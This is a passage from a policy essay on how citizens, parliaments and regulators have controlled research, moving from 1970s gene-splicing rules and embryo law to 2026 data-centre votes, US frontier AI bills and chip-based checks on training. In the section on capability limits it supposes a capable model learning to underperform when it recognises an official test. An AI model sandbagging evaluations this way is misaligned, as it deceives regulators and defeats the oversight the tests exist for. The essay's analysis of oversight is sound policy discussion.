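Suppose that the representatives consider a treatment for dementia twice as valuable as a malaria vaccine. Experts think that $100 million would give a 5 per cent chance of the treatment or a 20 per cent chance of the vaccine. If the vaccine is worth 1 unit and the treatment 2, the money has an expected value of 0.1 units when spent on dementia and 0.2 when spent on malaria. The representatives should therefore choose malaria, although they care more about dementia. (The figures are invented.)

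The method is attractive because citizens decide what is valuable and experts decide what is feasible. But in this example, dementia research would have won if the experts had put the chance of a treatment at 15 per cent, so dementia researchers would have an incentive to give that estimate. When a few experts dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe dominated the study of leaded petrol, the representatives may have nobody else to ask.

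Kitcher does not think a country has to hold this discussion. Science could be well-ordered by luck, or because wise officials guessed what the representatives would have wanted. But this makes the ideal hard to use. Nobody can observe what an imaginary group would have decided, so a minister and a critic could both claim that it would have agreed with them.

After months of lessons from experts, real representatives might no longer think like the people they represent, who could reject their conclusions. Kitcher's first version also concerned a single society, although people in poor countries have the most to gain from a different medical agenda. He later included all of humanity, which makes the ideal fairer but even harder to approximate. The ideal also doesn't show how a government could redirect companies, which pay for most American research. It is more useful for criticising a research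 agenda, such as one that neglects tropical diseases, than for writing one.

### Can the public know enough?

Polanyi's point about unforeseeable discoveries is a serious objection to any plan for basic research. In 2019 the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues traced private patents back to grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which organises much of its funding by disease. About half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

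This finding supports both sides. A government that funds research on one disease will see many of the benefits in other areas, but it also improves the chances of progress against that disease. Bush himself wrote that some fraction of basic research is certain to prove useful, though nobody can predict which projects will. A government can therefore plan for useful results overall without predicting individual successes.

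Unpredictability is also less of a problem at later stages of research. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident in 1928, but turning it into a drug for an army was a well-defined task, and governments organised it well.

Most voters cannot tell a promising experiment from a hopeless one, but neither Kilgore nor Kitcher asked them to. The harder choices are between fields, where scientists have less of an advantage. A leading physicist knows little about malaria and is not an expert on whether a telescope is worth more than a vaccine. In Polanyi's chain of overlapping judgements, scientists compare discoveries by their scientific merit (plausibility, accuracy, importance to theory, interest and originality), not by how much the public needs them. Whether ordinary citizens can make such comparisons well is a practical question that trials of citizen panels have begun to answer.

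### Freedom, injustice and capture

Some defenders of science would object to public control even if the public were fully informed. They regard inquiry as a freedom, like speech or worship, that other people have no right to vote away.

This is a good argument against banning ideas, but a weak one against setting priorities. A poet is free to write without being entitled to a grant. Nor does the freedom to study a virus include the freedom to expose the neighbours to it. Cases are harder to decide when the knowledge itself may do harm. Kitcher argues that researchers sometimes have a duty not to pursue a question, for instance when prejudiced people would probably use weak evidence to hurt a disadvantaged group. But he opposes legal bans on such research because he thinks they would make the prejudice worse.

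Majorities can also be unjust. They may neglect rare diseases or put dangerous laboratories near people with little influence. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service, which answered to elected governments, left about 400 Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to study how the disease progressed. Public control did not protect them, though private control might not have either. The usual remedy is to give individuals rights that no vote can remove. Kitcher's scheme could include such rights among its ethical limits, but the representatives also set those limits, which weakens the protection.

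An organised group can also capture public bodies, including legislatures. In 1996 the US Congress, under pressure from the gun lobby, forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to use injury-prevention money to promote gun control. It also took away $2.6 million, the amount the agency had been spending on gun research. The agency largely stopped funding the subject for more than twenty years. Elected politicians had made the decision openly, and it left the public knowing less about a risk to itself.

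Leaving scientists in charge does not remove the danger of capture. Truman complained that the 1947 bill would let people who stood to receive the grants award them. Companies have an even more direct interest in their own research. The danger of capture is therefore a reason to divide power between several bodies and publish their reasons, rather than to let any one group decide alone.

### The case for innovation by default

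Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours free markets, has made one of the fullest cases against requiring innovators to get permission first. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will result. He thinks society can deal with other problems as they appear, through lawsuits, consumer protection law, education and changing habits.

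His main reason is that a policy of preventing every imaginable harm also prevents benefits that nobody has imagined yet. He credits the success of American internet companies to the US government's decision in the 1990s to let people build online services without prior approval. He also thinks people adapt better than critics expect. When cheap cameras appeared in the 1880s, many people feared for their privacy, but society gradually developed etiquette and laws for using cameras.

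Delay can also lead to deaths. In the 1970s the American pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that beta blockers, a type of heart drug already in use in Europe, could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year while regulators delayed approving them. The people who die waiting for a drug are hard to identify, so officials get less blame for those deaths than for harm caused by a drug they approved. But one beta blocker, practolol, damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s.

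Suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether a new drug is safe. If it is safe, 10,000 people would die because of the delay. If it is dangerous, releasing it untested would kill 100,000 people before anyone noticed. Testing saves lives on average if the chance that the drug is dangerous is more than about 9 per cent. If releasing a dangerous drug would kill 10 million people instead, testing saves lives on average when that chance is more than about 0.1 per cent.

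Thierer's default therefore works best for products like cameras, whose harms are modest, visible and reversible. It works badly when the damage is very large or, as Collingridge warned, appears only after it has become hard for society to change course. Thierer makes an exception for serious harm, but he puts the burden of proof on the critics. Leaded petrol would have passed his test in 1925, because the experts who feared it could not yet prove it was harming the public.

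Vallor rejects the related claim by AI companies that regulation would slow their safety work. She compares it to the promises of kings who offered their subjects protection in return for unchecked power. She also warns that neglecting risks could delay AI by provoking a public backlash like those that held back nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. Her historical point is plausible, although strict regulation also made nuclear power slower and more expensive to build.

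### Applying the objections to direction, pace and risk

People often use these objections against public control in general, but each is stronger against some kinds of control than others:

| Objection | Control of direction | Control of pace | Control of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee discoveries | Strong for basic research, weak for development | Weak, since a government can slow work it cannot predict | Weak, since unknown effects are a reason for care |
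| Voters lack knowledge | Strong for single projects, weak for broad goals | Moderate, since the right speed depends on technical forecasts | Moderate, since experts must measure the risk that citizens accept |
| Inquiry is a freedom | Weak for funding, strong for bans | Strong if limits cover harmless private research | Weak if the work endangers others |
| Majorities can be unjust | Strong, since small groups may get no funding | Moderate, since those who need a product most may be few | Strong, since a majority can put the danger on others |
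| Public bodies are slow or captured | Moderate, since lobbies compete for funds | Moderate, since rivals may lobby to delay each other | Strong, since a captured regulator gives false reassurance |
| Delay has victims | Weak, unless money leaves urgent work | Strong | Strong for small, reversible harms, weak for catastrophes |

Polanyi's objection can even support controlling the pace of research. If nobody can foresee what research will produce, nobody can foresee all its dangers, and going more slowly gives people time to notice them. But a slowdown is certain to harm people who are waiting for a cure, while its benefits depend on what others do with the time. A government that asks for a slowdown should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn or build before research speeds up again.

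## What happened when citizens or parliaments did decide?

Voters, lay panels and parliaments have all made decisions about research, and their record can help show how much the objections to public control matter in practice. The cases below are famous ones, not a random sample. Decisions often become famous because they went unusually well or badly, so these cases can show what is possible but not what usually happens.

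| Case | Who decided | What they had to go on | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | Nine residents, then the city council | Five months of questioning experts | Yes, every laboratory in the city |
| Embryo research in Britain, 1984–2015 | A committee of inquiry, then Parliament | A two-year inquiry and later scientific reviews | Yes, under criminal law |
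| Danish consensus conferences, from 1987 | Panels of lay people | Briefings and experts they helped to choose | No |
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–95 | Congress, advised by its own experts | Long technical reports | No |
| Swiss votes on genetic engineering, 1998 and 2005 | All voters | An official booklet and rival campaigns | Yes |
| US data-centre votes, November 2026 | Local voters | Campaigns and local experience | Some did |

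### Scientists at Asilomar, residents in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying dangerous new genes might escape and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on how to resume. They decided to match the precautions to the likely danger and to avoid a few experiments for the time being.

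In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on these discussions. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from P1 (the lowest) to P4, but they bound only scientists who received NIH money. The people at Asilomar knew more about the hazards than anyone else, but Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that they discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should, and gave communities near the laboratories no part in managing it.

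Harvard was then planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan when a secretary noticed a newspaper article, and he called public hearings. He asked whether the work would be safer in an isolated place than in one of the most crowded cities in the country. In July the city council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to *Current Opinion*, an account from the time by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. Historians describe the terms differently. Scheffler writes that the halt covered all recombinant DNA work, while *A Controversy On Tape* says it lasted six months.

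The council also created a review board. The city manager decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected antagonism, according to his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead appointed nine residents, including physicians, a former mayor and neighbourhood leaders. None was a working research scientist. The board met for five months and cross-examined experts on both sides.

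It recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which the council passed 9–0, made these conditions binding. Laboratories had to train their staff, use specially weakened organisms in all P3 work, and try to detect whether those organisms survived in workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community representative. The city banned P4 work and could fine a violator $200 a day or close the laboratory. Unlike today's American policy on DNA synthesis screening, the ordinance also covered people with no federal funding.

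The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson disagreed about the research, but both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Their praise is a good answer to the objection that ordinary people can't learn enough to judge research. But the board had months to study one fairly narrow question. It declined to consider the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, so unlike Philip Kitcher's ideal representatives, it never tried to choose the goals of research.

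It is hard to tell whether the ordinance made anyone safer. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria, which the company said were harmless, down a sink in Cambridge. Recombinant DNA research has caused no known epidemic in Cambridge or in places with looser rules. By the end of the 1970s most biologists thought they had overestimated the danger, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines.

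The effect on research is clearer. Some scientists lost time at first. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere, and the chemist Walter Gilbert, who feared delays, did important experiments at Britain's biological warfare laboratories. Yet in 1980 Biogen, which Gilbert had co-founded, chose Cambridge for its American laboratory. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and preferred strict rules to uncertain ones. "There is a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge," its lawyer told The Harvard Crimson (1980).

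Another company, the Genetics Institute, learned the same lesson when it first tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to question the plan, the city refused a permit, and its aldermen seemed ready to ban the research. The company then met hundreds of worried residents in Boston, and it settled in Cambridge in 1982.

The Cambridge council accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and by the time Biogen arrived, the committee that enforced them had lost too many members to act. Biogen worked with the city to revive the ordinance and extend it to manufacturing. It accepted inspections but persuaded the city not to review its permit from scratch every year. Biogen therefore helped write the rules that would bind it, although the council debated them in public and passed them 8–1.

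Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists credit the hearings for this. The hearings probably deserve only some of the credit, because the universities would have attracted companies anyway. The industry also grew quickly around San Francisco, where Genentech chose its site partly to avoid local rules. Still, strict public control did not drive biotechnology out of Cambridge.

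### Embryo research in Britain

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into what the law should allow. Her committee had 16 members, including doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. In 1984 it recommended that a new authority should license research on human embryos, and that nobody should keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days.

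At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". Three members of her committee opposed all embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

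In 1985 the British House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned research on human embryos, but the bill ran out of time. Meanwhile the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, so the field regulated itself until Parliament decided. Scientists and patients used those years to explain how the research could help families with inherited diseases. In April 1990 MPs approved the research by 364 to 193 in a free vote.

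The resulting Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) and made it a crime to do embryo research without a licence. Most of the authority's members must come from outside medicine and embryo research, which makes capture by scientists less likely. According to the HFEA, the Act set the limit for research on embryos at 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first.

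British embryo research has done well under this strict law. Parliament allowed work on stem cells in 2001, and in 2016 the authority licensed a London laboratory to edit genes in embryos. Since 1996 the US Congress has refused to fund research that destroys embryos, but it has never set a national limit for private laboratories. British scientists need more permission than privately funded American scientists, but they can get public money for embryo research.

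In 2015, after several expert reviews and a public consultation, the UK Parliament approved mitochondrial donation by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can be fatal. In the treatment, doctors move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. A daughter born this way would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

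The authority still had to approve each patient. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children, none with signs of mitochondrial disease. This had taken them ten years, and some women ran out of time to have the treatment. In the United States, Congress used a clause in a spending bill to stop regulators from considering the treatment, and in 2016 a New York doctor announced that he had used the technique in Mexico. Few legislators had debated the ban, which moved at least one treatment to a country with less supervision.

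### Should Britain extend the 14-day limit?

For a generation, the 14-day limit did not restrict scientists in practice because nobody could grow embryos for that long. Bristows' *Human embryo research* notes that the idea would have been "purely imaginary" to the people who drafted the law. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, not for technical reasons.

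In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit, and BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* sets out the scientific case. Researchers know little about development after the second week, and studying it might help explain miscarriages and genetic conditions. In *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson acknowledges that some people oppose all embryo research, while others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before Parliament allows any extension.

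The public may be willing to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* describes a study whose participants largely favoured a change, though some feared it could lead to genetically altered humans. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced that more than 100 people from across the UK would meet to study the options.

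A sceptic could object that a limit isn't real if it is lifted as soon as it restrains anyone. The new techniques mean that the rule now prevents useful research, but they haven't changed the facts about twinning that helped to justify it. On the other hand, Warnock's committee chose 14 days partly to reassure the public, and a later public may need less reassurance. Scientists have so far kept to the limit while asking Parliament to change it, which is evidence that the law controls them.

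### Advice without power

In the mid-1980s the Danish parliament set up a Board of Technology to encourage public debate. From 1987 the board ran consensus conferences, in which about a dozen lay people judged a technology. They spent two weekends learning about the subject, wrote their own questions and helped choose the experts. After questioning the experts in public, they wrote a report for parliament and the press.

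The reports were not binding, but some seem to have had an effect. The first panel studied gene technology in farming and industry, and parliament then left genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research programme. After a 1989 panel criticised the irradiation of food, parliament allowed it only for dried spices. Richard Sclove, who promoted the Danish method in the United States, credited the panels with both decisions. Politicians may already have favoured these restrictions, and a panel can also influence a decision just by showing them that a cautious policy would be popular.

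The US Congress chose expert advice instead. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, under a board of six senators and six representatives split equally between the parties. The office consulted outside specialists and interest groups, then set out Congress's options without recommending one. It produced about 750 studies. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. The office's supporters said its criticism of one government computer project had saved $368 million, compared with its yearly budget of about $22 million.

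Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Republicans had just won both houses on a promise to shrink government, and they wanted to begin with Congress itself. They complained that the reports often arrived too late to be useful and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some also resented its doubts about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. The House voted to save the office, but the final budget included only enough money to close it.

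Denmark's board lost its public grant in the 2012 budget, when a new government was looking for savings, and became a private foundation. Both bodies were cheap, so cutting their funding saved little. But their reports were not binding, so few voters would miss them, and the politicians who received the advice also controlled the money. By comparison, the British embryo authority survived a 2010 government plan to abolish it, probably in part because clinics and laboratories could not legally work without a licensing body.

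### Two Swiss votes

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. In June 1998 they voted on whether to ban genetically modified animals, the release of any modified organism into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Every voter received an official booklet with arguments from both sides. The drug industry spent heavily to oppose the ban, and scientists, who seldom demonstrate, marched against it. Two-thirds of voters rejected it. Parliament, which had promised stricter rules, passed a gene technology law in 2003.

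In November 2005 voters considered a much narrower proposal, a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially that did not restrict research. The proposal was accepted by 55.7 per cent of voters and by every canton. Parliament has repeatedly extended the ban, which now runs until 2030. The two results suggest that voters can distinguish between a technology and one of its uses, although the campaign spending may explain part of the difference.

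The ban had side effects for research even though it exempted field trials. Vandals attacked a wheat trial near Zurich in 2008. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated in 2011 that for every euro spent on research in such Swiss trials, another 78 cents went on security and 48 cents on biosafety and official oversight. The vote did little to slow the technology abroad, where the Basel company Syngenta went on developing and selling modified seeds.

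### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Critics of public control can point to genetically modified (GM) crops as a case where the public was wrong and poor people suffered as a result. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. A 2014 meta-analysis of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent on average. Yet in a 2014 Pew survey only 37 per cent of American adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88 per cent of scientists.

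Governments listened to people who doubted GM crops. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe food shortage, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. In 2000 scientists announced Golden Rice, which could prevent blindness and death from a lack of vitamin A. The Philippines did not approve it for farmers until 2021, and a court withdrew the approval in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life over a decade in India alone. Opponents were not responsible for all of that loss, since the first version of the rice contained too little of the nutrient and some later ones yielded poorly. But losing even a small fraction of those years to a mistaken fear would be terrible.

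Defenders of the public reply that safety was only part of the dispute. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues held focus groups in five European countries and reported in 2001 that participants asked who needed the crops, who would profit and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They did not demand zero risk. Europeans readily used insulin made by genetically modified bacteria, so most can't have objected to the technique itself.

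Their questions had a basis in fact. Companies patented GM seeds and forbade farmers to save them for planting the next year. In 2013 the US Supreme Court unanimously sided with the seed company Monsanto against an Indiana farmer who had grown its patented soybeans without paying. The crops also changed how people farmed. British trials found in 2003 that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, because farmers could spray them with stronger herbicides. The trials found more weeds and insects in fields of GM maize than in fields of conventional maize.

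This reply makes the public look more reasonable, but it does not justify blocking Golden Rice, whose developers let poor farmers replant it for free. A country worried about patents could have changed its patent law. European approval procedures made the confusion worse because they covered risks to health and the environment but not ownership, so people with other objections had to present them as safety fears. In 2015 the EU let its members ban GM crops for reasons such as farm policy, and more than half did.

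### Do local votes stop data centres or move them?

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on data centres, large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, and the industry lost 40 of them (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped the industry (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

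Citizens rather than officials began more than half of the measures. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) quotes a Florida organiser who kept hearing about utility bills when he knocked on doors. People also worried about water, noise and air pollution. They could judge these issues from experience better than most technical questions, but no ballot covered how fast AI should advance or what it should be for.

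Some of the measures were only advisory, and even a binding one may come too late. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters backed a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. The developer Prologis already had permits for a 250-megawatt data centre and had spent more than $42 million on it. Nine days after the vote, it sued the city, arguing that a new rule cannot cancel an approved project. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre under the old rules because its developers had applied before the city tightened them. The longer a town waits, the more projects developers have a legal right to finish, which is a small-scale example of Collingridge's dilemma.

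A developer can also take a rejected project elsewhere. In Boulder City, Nevada, a company wanted to build a data centre on city land where it had planned a solar plant. In May 2026 the planning commission voted 6–1 against taking the idea further. Utah Public Radio's *This Nevada city rejected a data center* (2026) reports that in June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the project on federal land less than ten miles from the original site, and that city officials said nobody had consulted them. The company had already applied to both the city and the bureau in late 2025, according to Boulder City Review's *Data center proposal withdrawn* (2026). It withdrew its application to the city soon after the federal approval.

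On 1 September an appeals board in the Department of the Interior halted the project while it considered challenges from residents and environmental groups. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that the bureau had relied on an environmental review of a solar plant. KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) reports that the dispute was still unresolved in December. The city's refusal had led the project to move, and a national environmental law was needed to stop it, at least temporarily.

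Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, expects construction to shift to places that can't refuse it, such as federal land and West Virginia, where a state law exempts certain data centres from local rules. He also expects it to shift to areas too poor to turn down the tax revenue. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, finds that most bans are in and around cities, while more of the new facilities are going to rural areas. Some of those communities may want the jobs, so a move is not always unjust.

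Local votes against data centres mostly move construction elsewhere, and they slow the industry as a whole only when too few suitable towns are left. In a hypothetical case, developers want to build 100 data centres, one to a town, and 300 towns have enough land and power. If 60 towns refuse, the developers can still build all 100, but if 240 refuse, they can build only 60.

The United States may be getting closer to that point. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that several cities tightened their rules within days of the vote. State rules could have a larger effect. Maine's legislature passed a pause until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState. Kump cites an estimate that about 40 per cent of planned capacity is in states whose newly elected governors have promised to stop or pause construction.

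Even a national shortage of data centres would give the public only rough control over AI. The shortage might slow development, but companies would still decide how to use the computers they had. A developer could cut its medical research or safety testing to keep its most profitable chatbot running, and no local ballot measure would prevent it.

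## How could the public control the pace and direction of AI?

A local vote to keep a data centre out of a town does not distinguish useful AI models from dangerous ones. A government that wanted finer control would have to regulate the models themselves or change who gets the money and computers to build them. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged US Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. By early December members of Congress had written three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law.

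### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ over who does the testing, whether a developer needs permission to release a model, and whether the regulator can slow development.

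The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, for the version that reached the House of Representatives in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that version applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fell on developers that had revenues above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

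Each of these companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. The organisation would judge whether the company had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or did $1 billion in damage, and to which the model had contributed in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon. If the organisation thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a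 day.

The government could use this power to stop an emergency, but not to slow AI because voters thought it was advancing too fast. The regulator would have 180 days to write its main rules. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which now leaves stronger state laws in place and contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. MONITOR would require a developer to get government approval before releasing a model, much as a drug company does, whereas FRONTIER lets a developer release a model unless the government objects. Private verification organisations would again do the testing. Like Anthropic's pause in releases, such a licence would limit a company's releases more than its internal training and use of models, which matters if the company is using AI to build better AI.

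The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. When they published an outline in November, one of them, Sara Jacobs, said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before staff or customers used it. It would also require models to meet government standards and make developers liable if a model took unintended actions against outsiders.

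It is also the only one of the three that could directly control the pace of AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into development. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

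| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Private bodies with a licence | Private bodies | Government staff inside companies |
| Must a developer get approval before release? | No | Yes | It must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Can the regulator limit the growth of capabilities? | No | No | Yes |
| Sponsors | Democratic, after a bipartisan first version | Democratic | Bipartisan |

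Most measures in the strongest draft would also take 18 months to begin, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If a president signed the draft in July 2027, the limits on growth could not apply until January 2029. An ability that doubled every six months would be eight times greater by then. Unfinished bills also lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all three proposals will have to start again.

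A lack of money could hold back any of them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting, calls CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing. A June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Evaluators who depend on a company's engineers to explain its systems could easily come to share the company's view of those systems.

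### How a limit on growth might work

A regulator with the SAFE draft's powers could limit either the inputs to AI development or the capabilities that result. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were cutting the computation needed for a given level of language ability by roughly two-thirds each year.

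Suppose a regulator lets each developer double its training computation every year. If each unit of computation also becomes three times as productive every year, the effective increase is sixfold. To limit the effective increase to a doubling, the regulator would have to make developers cut their computation by a third each year. Any error in its estimate of efficiency would compound annually.

A limit on capabilities targets the right thing but depends on good tests. Developers now want high scores, which attract customers. Under a limit, they would want their models to do badly on the official tests and well everywhere else, and a capable model might learn to underperform when it recognised a test. Anthropic's models passed its biology tests, but the results did not prove that the models were dangerous. This suggests that regulators would often have to act on inconclusive results. They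 would probably do best to limit computation and use capability tests to adjust the limit.

### From slowing down to stopping

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

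Under the second condition, even a system that every expert thought safe would need the public's consent. But the statement does not specify which public must consent or how to measure that consent. The first condition has a problem too, because scientists may be unable to agree that a system is safe without building something close to it. Supporters can answer that a developer who cannot give good evidence of safety in advance should not impose the risk on everyone else.

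Senator Bernie Sanders' bill of September 2026 has no such conditions. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On 7 December, California legislators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). A temporary ban is easier to defend if the danger is uncertain. However, a developer could wait it out, and the same argument would resume when it ended unless people had learned more about the danger in the meantime.

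A state or national ban would not bind developers abroad. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot force countries to agree. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel only gives advice.

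### Checking compliance through chips and data centres

Countries that agreed to limit AI would each want to know whether the others were cheating. They couldn't observe each other's algorithms from outside, but training a frontier model takes equipment that is hard to hide.

A developer would need thousands of chips to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations within a year. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip first sold in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice training uses perhaps 40 per cent of that. One chip would therefore need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, and 10,000 chips would need more than nine months. A developer with 100,000 chips could finish in about a month, but the chips would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Newer chips are faster, so the time and number of chips needed keep falling.

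The supply of chips is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. A government can therefore ask a few companies where the chips went. Inspectors can look for large buildings with large power supplies.

Inspectors who find a data centre may not know what it is being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. To tell these uses apart, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a coded fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of that training to check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

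Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a cheat used a fraction *p* of a country's chips and inspectors examined *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the cheat's would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a country secretly used 10,000 of its million chips, or 1 per cent, to train a banned model, inspecting 300 chips at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000.

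The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are, and they may not. Hashim and colleagues report that in December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and he said he had been unaware of it. Shavit's scheme would also need changes to chips, and those changes would not help with the millions already in use. The scheme would become less effective as efficiency improved, because a banned model might eventually need only a few thousand chips. Hardware checks are therefore good enough to police very large training runs for some years, but not to enforce a permanent ban.

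### What can an opinion poll authorise?

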